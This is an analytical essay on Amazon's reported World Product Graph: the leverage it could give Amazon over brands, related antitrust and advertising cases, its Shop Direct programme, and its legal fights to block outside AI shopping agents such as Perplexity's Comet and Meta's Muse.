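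California's case is closer to the position of Coca-Cola or P&G because it concerns Amazon's wholesale vendors. In April 2026 the state secured the release of a largely unredacted court filing. According to Quartz (2026), the filing describes Amazon telling vendors to "fix" or "raise" prices on other retailers' websites. Vendors that refused allegedly faced limits on advertising, demands for compensation or the removal of their products. In one example, Amazon contacted Levi Strauss to get Walmart to raise the price of a pair of trousers from $25.47 to $29.99. In a message quoted in the California Attorney General's *Naming Names*, what appears to be a vendor offers to withdraw products from a competing shop that did not "fix" the problem within the week.

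Amazon said it would respond in court, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California says Amazon pressured retailers to boost prices on their websites*. The state chose these examples to support its case, and no court has decided whether they show a violation. If they are accurate, Amazon could already pressure a brand as large as Levi's without a World Product Graph.

The graph could make such pressure easier to apply. Before Amazon can object to a lower price elsewhere, it has to know that the other shop is selling the same item. If a manufacturer supplied the GTIN and pack size of everything it makes, Amazon would be less likely to confuse a box of six with a box of twelve, and could compare prices for products it had never stocked. The manufacturer could therefore help Amazon monitor prices without supplying any price data. None of the reports says that Amazon plans to use the data this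 way.

### Advertising beside the answers

Amazon's advertising business, the third-largest digital advertising platform after Google's and Meta's, took in nearly $70 billion in 2025, mostly from search advertising, according to Retail Dive. Complete product data could make brands willing to pay more for ads. Once an assistant has data showing that three brands of oat bars are free of nuts, being nut-free no longer sets any of the three apart, and a brand that wants to appear first may have to pay for the position.

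Suppose an advertisement would bring a brand 20 extra sales at a profit of $2 each. The brand would pay up to $40 for it. If two rivals value the space equally and bid what it is worth to them, the price will reach $40 and Amazon will collect the whole gain. Advertising aimed at AI agents may be worth less, since the "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product in Allouah and colleagues' experiment. But Amazon can show an advertisement directly to the shopper in its own assistant.

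Brands have a reason to ask how Amazon would set those prices, because its existing auctions are in dispute. On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon, alleging that it had secretly added surcharges since 2019. Amazon had told advertisers that it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. If the oat-bar maker bids $3 for a click but needs only $1.51 to win, it pays $1.51 in a simple second-price auction.

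Amazon says it also estimates the market value of each space and calls the estimate a "soft reserve". If the oat-bar maker bids $3 and the estimate is $2.40, it pays $2.40. If the estimate is $3.50, it still gets the space but pays its full bid. The FTC alleges that the share of winners paying their full bid for the main type of advertisement rose from between 30% and 40% in 2021 to about 80% in 2024.

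Amazon replies that nobody pays more than they bid, and that from 2019 to 2024 the average price of a click stayed flat after inflation while the average winning bid halved. It says it now gives more weight to an advertisement's relevance, so 92% of the winners in 2024 were not the highest bidders. It also reports that the rate at which shoppers bought advertised products rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025.

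The two sides' figures are compatible. If bids halved while prices stayed flat, the gap between bid and price must have shrunk, as the FTC describes. Advertisers may have received better results for each click and also paid more than they would have in the auction they thought they were in. The court will have to decide whether Amazon misled them.

Who sets the price matters more to a brand considering the World Product Graph. Amazon says in its defence that nobody, including Amazon, can predict the reserves in advance, which The Next Web found striking for a business of this size. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) alleges that advertisers could not discover the surcharges because Amazon limited the auction data it gave them. A brand might face the same difficulty if Amazon sold places in an assistant's answers.

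### Private labels and Amazon's buyers

Amazon sells other companies' brands and competes with them through its private labels. Marketplace sellers have long worried that it uses their confidential data to compete. In April 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data on individual sellers while developing private-label products. Amazon said its policy forbade this, and it opened an internal investigation. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, told a congressional committee in July that he could not guarantee that no one had ever broken the policy.

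The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its own investigation into Amazon in 2019. In November 2020 it reached the preliminary view that Amazon was dominant in marketplace services in France and Germany. SCL's *European Commission consults on Amazon commitments on marketplace seller data* (2022) summarises the Commission's objection that Amazon distorted competition by using independent sellers' business data to guide its own retail decisions. Amazon disagreed, and the case ended in a settlement without a final finding that Amazon had broken the law.

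These disputes concerned data on sales, prices and stock, which is more useful to a competitor than an ingredient list. They are also less relevant to a wholesale supplier, because when Amazon buys oat bars and resells them, it necessarily knows how many it sold and at what price, as any supermarket would.

A manufacturer's feed could add information about products that Amazon does not stock. Suppose the oat-bar maker sends complete records for its 40 products, and other makers do the same. Amazon could then count how many bars on the market are free of nuts, have fewer than 150 calories and cost less than 80 cents. If thousands of shoppers ask for such a bar and only one exists, Amazon has found an opening for a private label. Amazon already has the shoppers' questions, which are the most valuable part of this calculation, but without the manufacturers' records it would be less sure that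 the gap was real.

Amazon's purchasing staff could use the records too. They might notice that two suppliers' detergents have nearly the same ingredients and ask the one charging more to justify its price. They might also see that P&G makes a larger, cheaper pack for another chain and demand the same pack for Amazon.

The risk is much greater if the feed includes facts that are not yet public. If the oat-bar maker tells Amazon in January about a flavour it will launch in September, Amazon has eight months to prepare its own version or negotiate with a rival. Amazon would gain far less from the same facts in September, when anyone can buy a box. A manufacturer can avoid most of this risk by sending new records only shortly before the product goes on sale.

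### What would it cost to leave?

Amazon's leverage over a manufacturer would depend on how much the company would lose in the future by leaving. If the manufacturer had spent $300,000 connecting its records to Amazon, that expense alone would give Amazon no leverage, because the money would be gone whether the company stayed or left.

That loss may grow over time. The manufacturer might stop employing the people who corrected its listings by hand. It might organise its records around Amazon's fields and then have to rework them for anyone else. It might also come to depend on Amazon's reports about what shoppers ask. It could reduce the loss by keeping its master records in a common format, such as GS1's, and translating them for Amazon.

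If a manufacturer stopped supplying data, Amazon would probably lose little at first, especially if it could keep the data it already had. If 10% of the manufacturer's records change each year, 90% of Amazon's copies will still be correct a year later. The manufacturer could lose recommendations immediately if the assistant gives less weight to records that nobody is updating. It would also have to worry about the outdated 10%, which might fail to list a new allergen in a recipe. A manufacturer therefore has the most bargaining power before it delivers the first file.

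### Can two brands both supply data and both regret it?

Each brand's decision also affects its competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that brands A and B each earn $10 million a year and must decide separately whether to supply data. If only one supplies data, Amazon's assistant recommends that brand more often, which shifts $3 million of profit to it from the other. Each brand that joins also makes the assistant more useful and strengthens Amazon's position, which costs A and B $1 million each through higher advertising prices and worse wholesale terms. In each cell, A's profit comes first and B's second.

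| | B does not supply data | B supplies data |
|---|---|---|
| A does not supply data | $10m, $10m | $6m, $12m |
| A supplies data | $12m, $6m | $8m, $8m |

If B stays out, A earns $12 million by joining and $10 million by staying out. If B joins, A earns $8 million by joining and $6 million by staying out. A does better by joining in either case, and so does B. Both therefore join and earn $8 million each, less than the $10 million each earned before. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

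The result depends on three amounts: the profit that a lone supplier takes from its rival (s), the cost that each participant imposes on every brand (c), and the extra profit that better data creates without taking it from the rival (g). A brand gains by joining if s + g is greater than c. If both brands join, both end up worse off when g is less than 2c. In the first table, s is 3, c is 1 and g is 0. The next table changes one number at a time.

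| Changed assumption | What the brands do | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both supply data | $8m |
| Supplying alone wins little business (s = 0.5) | Neither supplies data | $10m |
| Better data creates new profit (g = 3) | Both supply data | $11m |
| Amazon gains no leverage (c = 0) | Both supply data | $10m |

The first change may apply to a famous cola, which shoppers already ask for by name. It would also apply to any brand whose label Amazon could crawl accurately, since the assistant would have the facts whether or not the brand sent them. The second change has some support from experiments at Lazada and DoorDash, where filling in missing facts increased total sales or completed purchases. Neither experiment measured what brands later paid for advertising or conceded in negotiations, so they cannot show whether g is larger than 2c.

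The problem could get worse with more brands. If there are twenty and each one that joins costs every brand $100,000, a brand deciding whether to join sees only the $100,000 its own decision would cost it. Once all twenty have joined, each has lost $2 million. The brands could avoid this by agreeing not to join, but an agreement among competitors to withhold something from a customer could break competition law. They might also escape if each could withdraw cheaply once the others had joined and the early advantage had gone, which is another reason the cost of leaving matters.

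The research firm Forrester describes similar pressure in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, which imagines five outcomes of a partnership that Amazon and OpenAI announced in February 2026. In one, most companies with products to sell conclude that they have "no choice but to send a feed", including those that had earlier decided against selling on Amazon. Amazon and OpenAI also share data on what consumers search for and buy in this scenario. Forrester stresses that nobody knows how the partnership will develop. The feeds are the ones that Amazon began accepting for Shop Direct in March, months before the World Product Graph became public.

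Forrester adds that brands would keep control because shoppers would still read the content and pay on the brand's own site. That argument applies less well to the World Product Graph, because a shopper who gets a full answer from Amazon's assistant may never visit the brand's site, and most people buy Coca-Cola's drinks from other companies' shops.

The article cites no survey of brands to support the scenario. It does cite a February 2026 survey of shoppers, in which 71% of American adults who use the internet had searched for products on Google in the past month and 54% had done so on Amazon. A brand that refused Amazon a feed could still reach customers in many other ways, but it might feel forced to supply one if it expected its closest rival to do so.

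### Why the data might give Amazon little power

There is a good case that supplying product data would hardly change the bargaining position of Coca-Cola, Bayer or P&G with Amazon, partly because much of the information is already on the pack. Amazon can photograph a can of Coca-Cola or crawl a supermarket's page, so Coca-Cola gives up little by sending the same facts and could not gain much by withholding them. If it refused, Amazon would probably still describe its drinks, but with more mistakes.

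Large brands also bring shoppers to Amazon. An assistant that could not find Coca-Cola or Tide would look broken, and customers who wanted them might take the rest of their shopping elsewhere. Coca-Cola could therefore refuse unreasonable terms at little risk.

Amazon, in turn, needs reliable records from these companies to correct its assistant and check its crawler. Amazon is the one asking for data, and it reportedly raised the matter with P&G at "CEO level". If the assistant came to rely on a manufacturer's feed as the authority on allergens or doses, losing that feed would hurt Amazon too, because it would have to choose between old records and less reliable ones from the web.

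Finally, a manufacturer can send the same data to Walmart, Google and OpenAI unless it has agreed not to. If every assistant can tell shoppers that the honey bars are free of nuts, they have no reason to prefer Amazon's for that information. A brand that is easy to find everywhere loses less by leaving any one service. P&G sells more to Walmart than to Amazon, so it has good reason to keep Walmart's data just as good.

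These arguments are convincing for printed facts about famous products. They are weaker for the oat-bar maker, which Amazon could replace with another brand and lose almost nothing. Amazon would also still decide the order of the products in its assistant's answers and the price of advertisements beside them, and both powers would become more valuable if more people asked the assistant what to buy. The three large companies probably risk less by handing over their own label facts than by helping to build a service that many shoppers come to rely on.

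### Would competition law protect a wholesale supplier?

The EU has the most relevant rules on data. In December 2022, the European Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Amazon, including a promise not to use independent sellers' non-public marketplace data to benefit its own retail business (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2022). *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice*, a statement from the European consumer organisation BEUC, notes that the promise covers Amazon's sales of both branded goods and its own products.

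Amazon's data commitment protects companies that sell on its marketplace. If Coca-Cola sells drinks wholesale to Amazon, which resells them, Coca-Cola is a supplier rather than an independent seller, so the commitment probably does not cover the data it sends in that role. If Coca-Cola also ran its own shop on the marketplace, the commitment would cover non-public data about that shop. The commitment lasts five years, until December 2027. The imagined press release for the World Product Graph is dated October 2027, only about two months before the commitment ends.

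The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, has no such end date. Since March 2024, it has barred Amazon from using non-public data to compete with the business users that provide or generate that data while using certain services. Business users are companies that offer goods or services to consumers through a service designated under the law. The Commission has designated Amazon's marketplace and its advertising business.

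A wholesale supplier does not use the marketplace in this way, because Amazon is the one selling to the consumer. But if P&G buys advertisements on Amazon, it may well count as a business user of the advertising service. The rule also covers data provided through services that support a designated one. P&G could argue that a product graph used to choose advertisements is such a service, and Amazon could answer that P&G supplied the data for a separate database. Nobody can settle this without knowing how Amazon would connect the graph to its other services. Even if P&G won the argument, the rule would protect its unpublished plans but not public information such as the ingredients on a bottle of detergent.

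The main US federal competition case against Amazon, which the FTC and a group of states filed in September 2023, would not settle the question of its leverage over brands. In 2024, Judge John Chun let the federal claims proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025) describes the claims as concerning Amazon's pricing policies. The plaintiffs say these policies cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the practices have produced lower prices and faster delivery, and that the FTC is wrong on the facts and the law.

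Both sides filed answers to each other's final requests on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December, according to Rhodes. Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, though scheduling problems could affect both this trial and California's, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. An FTC victory could restrict how Amazon penalises low prices elsewhere, but would not by itself stop Amazon from using a supplier's product data to plan a private label.

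California's case does cover wholesale suppliers, but it too is about prices. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026) announced in April that the court had rejected Amazon's attempt to win part of its defence without a trial, which was then due in January 2027. In August the state lost its request for an immediate order against the alleged price-fixing. According to Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid*, the judge criticised the state for making a last-minute request without showing that the conduct was continuing. The ruling leaves open whether Amazon broke the law in the past.

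Shoppers are pursuing similar claims in a Seattle federal court, arguing that Amazon's policies towards vendors raised the prices they paid to other sellers on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. A judge has let some of the shoppers proceed as a group, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*. None of these cases gives a supplier a clear right to control how Amazon uses the supplier's product data, so that protection would have to come mainly from the supplier's contract.

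### Which contract terms would help?

No outlet has reported what protections, if any, the three companies obtained. The terms below are examples of what a cautious manufacturer could ask for.

| Term | What it could require | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited uses | Amazon uses the data to identify products and answer shoppers' questions, and keeps them from its private-label and purchasing staff | Those staff reading the label or studying shoppers' searches |
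| Correction | The manufacturer's facts on allergens and doses override crawled ones, and Amazon fixes errors within 24 hours | Amazon choosing which other facts to mention |
| No exclusivity | The manufacturer may send the same data to anyone at the same time | Amazon having more shoppers than the other recipients |
| Audit | An independent firm checks each year who opened the records and why | Amazon changing a product's rank for reasons that the access records do not show |
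| Exit | Amazon deletes the supplied data within 30 days and does not punish the manufacturer for leaving | Amazon crawling the public facts again |

Unpublished data need stricter terms than facts printed on a label. A manufacturer might let Amazon keep old ingredient lists but insist that only a few named employees see data about a planned product before its launch. Withholding unpublished data would protect the manufacturer even better.

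The ban on punishing manufacturers for leaving would be the hardest term to enforce. If a manufacturer's sales fell after it left, Amazon could blame a new ranking model, and the manufacturer could not check. The contract could require Amazon to record any decision to rank the manufacturer's products lower, and let the auditor compare their rank with similar products' before and after the manufacturer left. The data agreement could also be kept separate from the wholesale contract, so that a dispute about one would not give Amazon grounds to end the other.

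Good terms could change the result for brands A and B. If they cut the cost that each participant imposes from $1 million to $250,000, both brands would still supply data, but each would earn $9.5 million instead of $8 million. Each brand would then be better off than before if better data added more than $500,000 to its profit.

Coca-Cola and P&G could probably negotiate such terms, especially while Amazon still needs well-known partners. A small manufacturer would more likely have to accept Amazon's standard terms. The protections in Coca-Cola's contract would not cover the maker of the oat bars unless Amazon also added them to those standard terms.

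## Would the data give Amazon an advantage over rival retailers and search companies?

Amazon's leverage over brands would grow if shoppers could not get equally good answers elsewhere. But in a 2025 Morgan Stanley survey, 57% of shoppers started their research on Google and 16% on Amazon. The gap was much smaller in the February 2026 survey that Forrester cited, at 71% for Google and 54% for Amazon. Those figures both include people who used both services. The two results are consistent if many people use both and go to Google first.

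Amazon does much better when people buy. EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales* forecast that Amazon would take 39.5% of US online retail sales in 2026. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 16%, because people also research things they buy in ordinary shops, but it helps explain the leaked document's concern about customers leaving Amazon to do their research. Data from Coca-Cola or P&G would help Amazon keep those customers only if it made Amazon's answers better than Google's, Walmart's or ChatGPT's, and those rivals may be able to get the same data.

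### Which data could a rival copy?

| Data | Where a rival could get them | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients, pack sizes, barcode numbers | The manufacturer, the label or a GS1 data pool | Very little |
| Prices and stock in other shops | Each shop's feed or website | The number of shops, and constant changes |
| Amazon's reviews and ratings | Amazon's public pages | Amazon's terms of use and its blocks on crawlers |
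| Searches and purchases on Amazon | Nowhere | Only Amazon has them |

A manufacturer can send every company the same label facts, and even an exclusive agreement would not stop a rival from reading the label.

Prices and stock are public too, but a copy of them soon goes out of date. If, for example, 2% of prices change each day, a rival that copies them once will have only about 55% right after thirty days (0.98³⁰). If 10% of ingredient lists change each year, a copy of those will still be about 99% right after a month. A company that wants to quote current prices therefore needs a lasting connection to every shop, or a crawler that constantly revisits each one.

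Anyone can read Amazon's reviews, but Amazon tries to stop other companies from collecting them in bulk. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) reported that Amazon had added six AI-related crawlers to its robots.txt, a public file that lists which pages automated visitors should avoid. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who noticed the change, thought it came too late to stop AI companies from training on Amazon's data because their datasets already contained it. That may be true of old reviews, which keep some of their value for years, but old data would not help a rival with a product released last month.

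The law partly protects Amazon's data from copying by rivals. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a dispute in which the company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that collecting public data did not break the main US law against hacking. A lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part by using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a permanent ban and $500,000 in damages. A rival that copied Amazon's reviews could face a similar contract claim, as could Amazon if it crawled shops whose terms forbid crawling.

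Rivals can't crawl Amazon's records of what people searched for and bought, but they have records of their own. Walmart knows what people buy from Walmart, including in its physical shops, and Google knows what they search for across the web. Either set of records might support recommendations about as good as Amazon's.

### How does Shop Direct work?

Amazon's Shop Direct programme already collects other shops' prices and stock information, which manufacturers cannot supply. Amazon launched the programme in February 2025 and began accepting product feeds through three syndicators, Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce, on 11 March 2026. According to PPC Land, shops send the same catalogue files they already supply to other partners, and the connection keeps prices and stock information up to date.

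Suppose the maker of the oat bars sells a gift box only on its own website and joins Shop Direct. A customer who searches Amazon for a gift may then see the box, with up to two buttons.

- If she taps "Shop Direct", a notice tells her that she is leaving Amazon, and she continues on the maker's website. The maker deals with her as it would with any other visitor.
- If she taps "Buy for Me", she stays on Amazon and confirms the address, tax, delivery charge and payment method. Amazon's AI agent then places the order on the maker's website. The maker receives her name and address, ships the box and handles any return.

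With Buy for Me, the maker gains a sale but learns less about its customer. Amazon has the customer's email address and a record of what else she looked at on its site, but PPC Land points out that the maker gets neither.

By March 2026 Shop Direct included more than 100 million products from more than 400,000 shops. Buy for Me had grown from 65,000 products at launch to over half a million in November 2025 and "tens of millions" in March. Amazon announced these totals on the day it opened the feeds, so most of the products had probably arrived by other routes, such as crawling. The 400,000 shops therefore include some that did not choose to take part. Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Expands Shop Direct Program* (2026) reported that some brands still said Buy for Me was operating on their sites without permission.

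The benefit to a typical shop is also uncertain. Amazon said it had referred customers to other shops "millions of times". Even ten million referrals would average only 25 visits per shop across 400,000 shops over about a year, and not every visit leads to a sale. Some shops may have received thousands of visits and most none. Salsify's strategy chief, Rob Gonzalez, called the programme a win for any merchant, but Salsify makes money by connecting merchants to such programmes.

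Joining has since become easier. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) described a new portal in November through which a shop can open an account, confirm that it owns its website, and share its catalogue directly or through a syndicator. EMARKETER had expected such a portal in March. Shop Direct was still available only to customers in the United States, and Amazon does not appear to have published a newer count of products or shops. Use of its assistant has grown in the meantime. Amazon said in October that more than 400 million people had used Alexa for Shopping over a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*).

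The portal is free, and in March Amazon took no commission on sales. Amazon would not tell EMARKETER how it might charge later, but EMARKETER expected it to seek revenue from advertising, services or transaction fees as the programme grew. A free programme attracts shops quickly, so the number of shops in it does not yet show what taking part is worth to them.

### The combination that would be hard to copy

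Shop Direct would supply Amazon with other shops' listings and prices, while the World Product Graph would supply manufacturers' product details. Suppose one shop's feed lists "Honey oat bar 6pk" for $4.50 and another's lists "Oat & honey bars, six" for $4.20. The manufacturer's record, with the GTIN and the ingredients, lets Amazon recognise them as the same product, tell a shopper that it contains no nuts, and send her to the cheaper shop. Google could also do this if it had both shops' feeds and the manufacturer's record.

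Amazon can combine the product data with records of what shoppers choose. If a shopper uses Buy for Me, Amazon knows what she asked, which products it showed her, what each one cost, and which one she bought from a shop that Amazon does not own. The shop knows only about its own sale, so it cannot tell, for example, that she rejected three other brands or asked for something without nuts. With enough of these records, Amazon could learn which product facts matter to people who ask a particular question, even for products it has never stocked.

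Amazon's rivals would each lack a different part of this data. Google doesn't sell the goods, so it depends largely on retailers to find out who bought them. Walmart sees both the search and the purchase, but mainly for products sold at Walmart. OpenAI may know more than any of them about what a shopper wanted, because she explained it in a conversation, but she often buys the product elsewhere.

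Amazon's records would also have gaps. A customer who taps the Shop Direct button completes her purchase on another shop's website, where Amazon may not see it. That shop handles returns too, so Amazon may never learn if she sends the product back.

Rivals could copy the label facts from Coca-Cola, Bayer and P&G more easily than any other part of this combination, but the other parts work badly without them. If Amazon failed to recognise that the two listings were for the same bars, it would split their purchase history and might tell a shopper that neither was popular.

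#### How much are the extra purchases worth?

Each additional record improves an estimate by less than the one before. If buyers' ratings of a product have a standard deviation of one star, the standard error of the average rating is one star divided by the square root of the number of ratings. The table compares Amazon with a rival that has a quarter as many ratings.

| Product | Amazon's ratings | Standard error | Rival's ratings | Standard error |
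|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous detergent | 10,000 | 0.01 stars | 2,500 | 0.02 stars |
| An obscure brand of oat bars | 16 | 0.25 stars | 4 | 0.5 stars |

No shopper would notice the difference for the detergent. For the oat bars, Amazon could tell a good product from a mediocre one with some confidence, while the rival would be close to guessing.

Amazon's larger customer base should therefore help it most with products that people seldom buy, which are also the ones small shops bring to Shop Direct. It would add little to what everyone already knows about Coca-Cola or Tide. The same probably applies to purchases and returns, although Amazon has published nothing that would test this.

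### What can manufacturers give Amazon's rivals?

Google built its own product database, the Shopping Graph, years before the World Product Graph became public, and said in 2025 that it held more than 50 billion listings. This figure can't be compared directly with Shop Direct's 100 million products, because one product sold by ten shops can account for ten listings. Google has also invited brand owners to send it product facts through its Manufacturer Center, so a manufacturer that agreed to supply Amazon would be providing data that Google has already asked for.

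OpenAI also accepts product feeds, but a manufacturer without its own shop could fill in only part of a record like the one for the blue mug.

According to Digital Commerce 360, Walmart and other retailers have let OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini help shoppers find their products and, in some cases, pay for them, while Amazon has generally discouraged outside agents and promoted its own. The table compares the four companies' positions.

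| Company | What a manufacturer can supply | What the company has itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Facts about products it sells and, reportedly, about those it doesn't | Searches, purchases, reviews and its own prices | Other shops' prices and stock |
| Google | Facts about its own brands | Searches across the web | Prices, stock and most purchase records |
| Walmart | Facts about products it sells | Purchases online and in physical shops, and its own prices | Questions that people ask elsewhere |
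| OpenAI | Descriptions and pictures, to go with a shop's offer | Conversations with shoppers | Prices, stock and most purchase records |

Walmart and OpenAI together hold most of what Amazon would have: the shopper's question, a large stock of goods with current prices, and a record of the purchase. But they are separate companies, and each has a reason to limit what it shares. Walmart would not want OpenAI to learn enough from its customers to send them to a cheaper shop, and OpenAI would not want to depend on one retailer. Amazon can combine its own records without negotiating with anyone, though privacy law may limit how it uses them.

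### Why does Amazon keep other companies' agents out?

Amazon also protects its position by barring outside shopping agents from its site. A barred agent can still get a drink's ingredients from Coca-Cola, but it cannot check the drink's current price on Amazon or order it there. The longest dispute is with Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for the user.

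SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reported that Perplexity had agreed to an earlier request to stop using AI agents to buy goods on Amazon, then resumed with its Comet browser. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. The complaint, as quoted by the blog Educated Guesswork, defends Amazon's right "to know and control who is accessing its private servers" and accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising. According to Futurism, Perplexity's blog post called Amazon's behaviour "not just bullying" but "bonkers".

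The case came to depend on how Perplexity's shopping assistant works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. When the user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser then carries out those instructions. Perplexity compared this to a browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon said it went well beyond that, and noted that Perplexity itself had likened the assistant to an efficient human shopper.

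In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. The hacking law applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the user was accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's summary, the judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the evidence that the assistant might not choose the best price or product.

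Amazon asked the court to reconsider and lost again on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which Judge Milan Smith wrote that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

Perplexity's August win covered only the temporary order and the hacking laws, and the judges said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of use as a contract. They also left open the possibility of a different result if an AI company's own servers contacted the website. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed a new version of its complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was contradicted by how its own servers behaved. Since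 the ruling rested on that behaviour, the accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon can prove it.

#### Muse and Grok

Meta's assistant, Muse, can also make purchases for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, but Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the assistant on 20 September. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, described the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying.

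Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. It also says agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages. Meta has not replied to the block, but it said at Muse's launch that the assistant could not see passwords or payment details, which go into secure storage.

Muse may be in a weaker legal position than Comet. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as running on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If so, Meta's computers request the pages from Amazon, which is close to the arrangement the Ninth Circuit left open. No court has ruled on Muse.

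The evidence about Grok, the AI from Elon Musk's xAI, is thinner. On 15 October, a user posted a screenshot on X of Amazon blocking his Grok shopping agent, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), a Chinese commentary. The warning closely resembles the one Muse's users saw, so the claim is plausible, but Amazon does not appear to have confirmed it. Musk told the user to let Grok buy from other shops, where it might find a lower price. Sakshi Post's *Musk Hints at Amazon Rival After Grok Shopping Bots Are Blocked* (2026) adds that he also suggested his companies might start a competitor to Amazon.

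#### How good are Amazon's reasons?

Amazon argues that shopping agents should respect a retailer's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. This standard is reasonable, and a shop has an interest in knowing whether a person or a program is using a customer's account. But the same standard supports the shop owners who found that Buy for Me was selling their products without their agreement. Amazon gave them a way to opt out, while it expects Meta and Perplexity to get its permission first.

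Security and advertising could both be real motives for Amazon to keep out other companies' shopping agents. Advertising brings in about a tenth of Amazon's revenue, by TechSpot's figures, and shoppers who let an agent choose a product may see no advertisements. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has also criticized the quality of outside agents. In October he called them "still not great, nor more convenient", according to Constantin. If that remains true, they are less of a threat to Amazon, and shoppers lose less when Amazon blocks them.

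Amazon's position on OpenAI is harder to interpret. The two companies have been partners since February 2026, but in September TechSpot still listed OpenAI, along with Google, among the companies whose agents Amazon was working to block. The partnership and the blocking are compatible if Amazon objects to agents that operate without its permission but is willing to work with OpenAI on agreed terms.

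People familiar with the project reportedly expected that outside agents would come to need the World Product Graph to find products. If that happened, Amazon could set the terms of access for all of them. It might charge an agent a fee or require it to show Amazon's advertisements, and refuse any company that did not accept. But if Grok's users get used to buying from other shops in the meantime, Amazon will have less to offer when it grants access.

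### Similar data everywhere, or a growing lead?

Manufacturers and shops might send the same data to every large service, which would then compete on the quality of its answers, on price and on delivery. Alternatively, Amazon's wider coverage might draw more shoppers. They would attract more suppliers, whose data would widen its coverage further.

Whether such a cycle speeds up or levels off depends on two rates. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that Amazon starts with good data on 10 percentage points more of the products shoppers ask about than its nearest rival has. Let *a* be the percentage points of shoppers Amazon gains from each point of this lead, and *b* the points that each point of shoppers gained adds to the lead, counting only data that suppliers give to Amazon and not to the rival. The first turn of the cycle adds 10*ab* points to the lead, and each later turn adds *ab* times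 the previous addition. If *ab* is less than 1, the additions shrink and the lead settles at 10 / (1 − *ab*) points, but if it is more than 1, each addition is larger than the last.

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *ab* | Amazon's eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers send the same data to everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 points |
| Some suppliers serve only Amazon | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 points |
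| Shoppers switch readily, and many suppliers serve only Amazon | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Keeps growing until few products or shoppers remain |

As the first row shows, Amazon's advantage depends heavily on what suppliers do. If they send all their product data to everyone, Amazon's lead cannot help it gain a larger one, however willing shoppers are to switch.

For label facts, the evidence suggests that *b* is low. Shops join Shop Direct with files they already send to other companies, and syndicators make money by delivering one client's data to many places. P&G also has good reason to keep Walmart's records up to date. A small firm with one person managing its listings is more likely to supply only the largest service, especially if each service requires a different format. But even that firm could reach several through a syndicator.

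Purchase records could drive a separate cycle that does not depend on what suppliers decide. As more people shop on Amazon, it collects more records, which improve its recommendations and attract more shoppers. Amazon had this advantage long before it asked Coca-Cola for data. The advantage is limited for popular products because each extra record adds less value. The World Product Graph would extend the advantage to goods Amazon does not sell, provided enough people use Buy for Me.

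No published figures measure either *a* or *b*, but several facts would point towards one outcome or the other.

| Fact | Favours similar data everywhere | Favours a growing lead |
|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturers' agreements allow | They may send the same data to anyone at the same time | Amazon gets some data first, or alone |
| Where shops in Shop Direct send their feeds | Most also supply Google or OpenAI | Many supply only Amazon |
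| Where shoppers begin their research | Amazon stays near 16% | Amazon's share rises quickly after its coverage widens |
| How accurate the assistants are on products Amazon doesn't sell | Rivals do about as well | Amazon makes far fewer mistakes |
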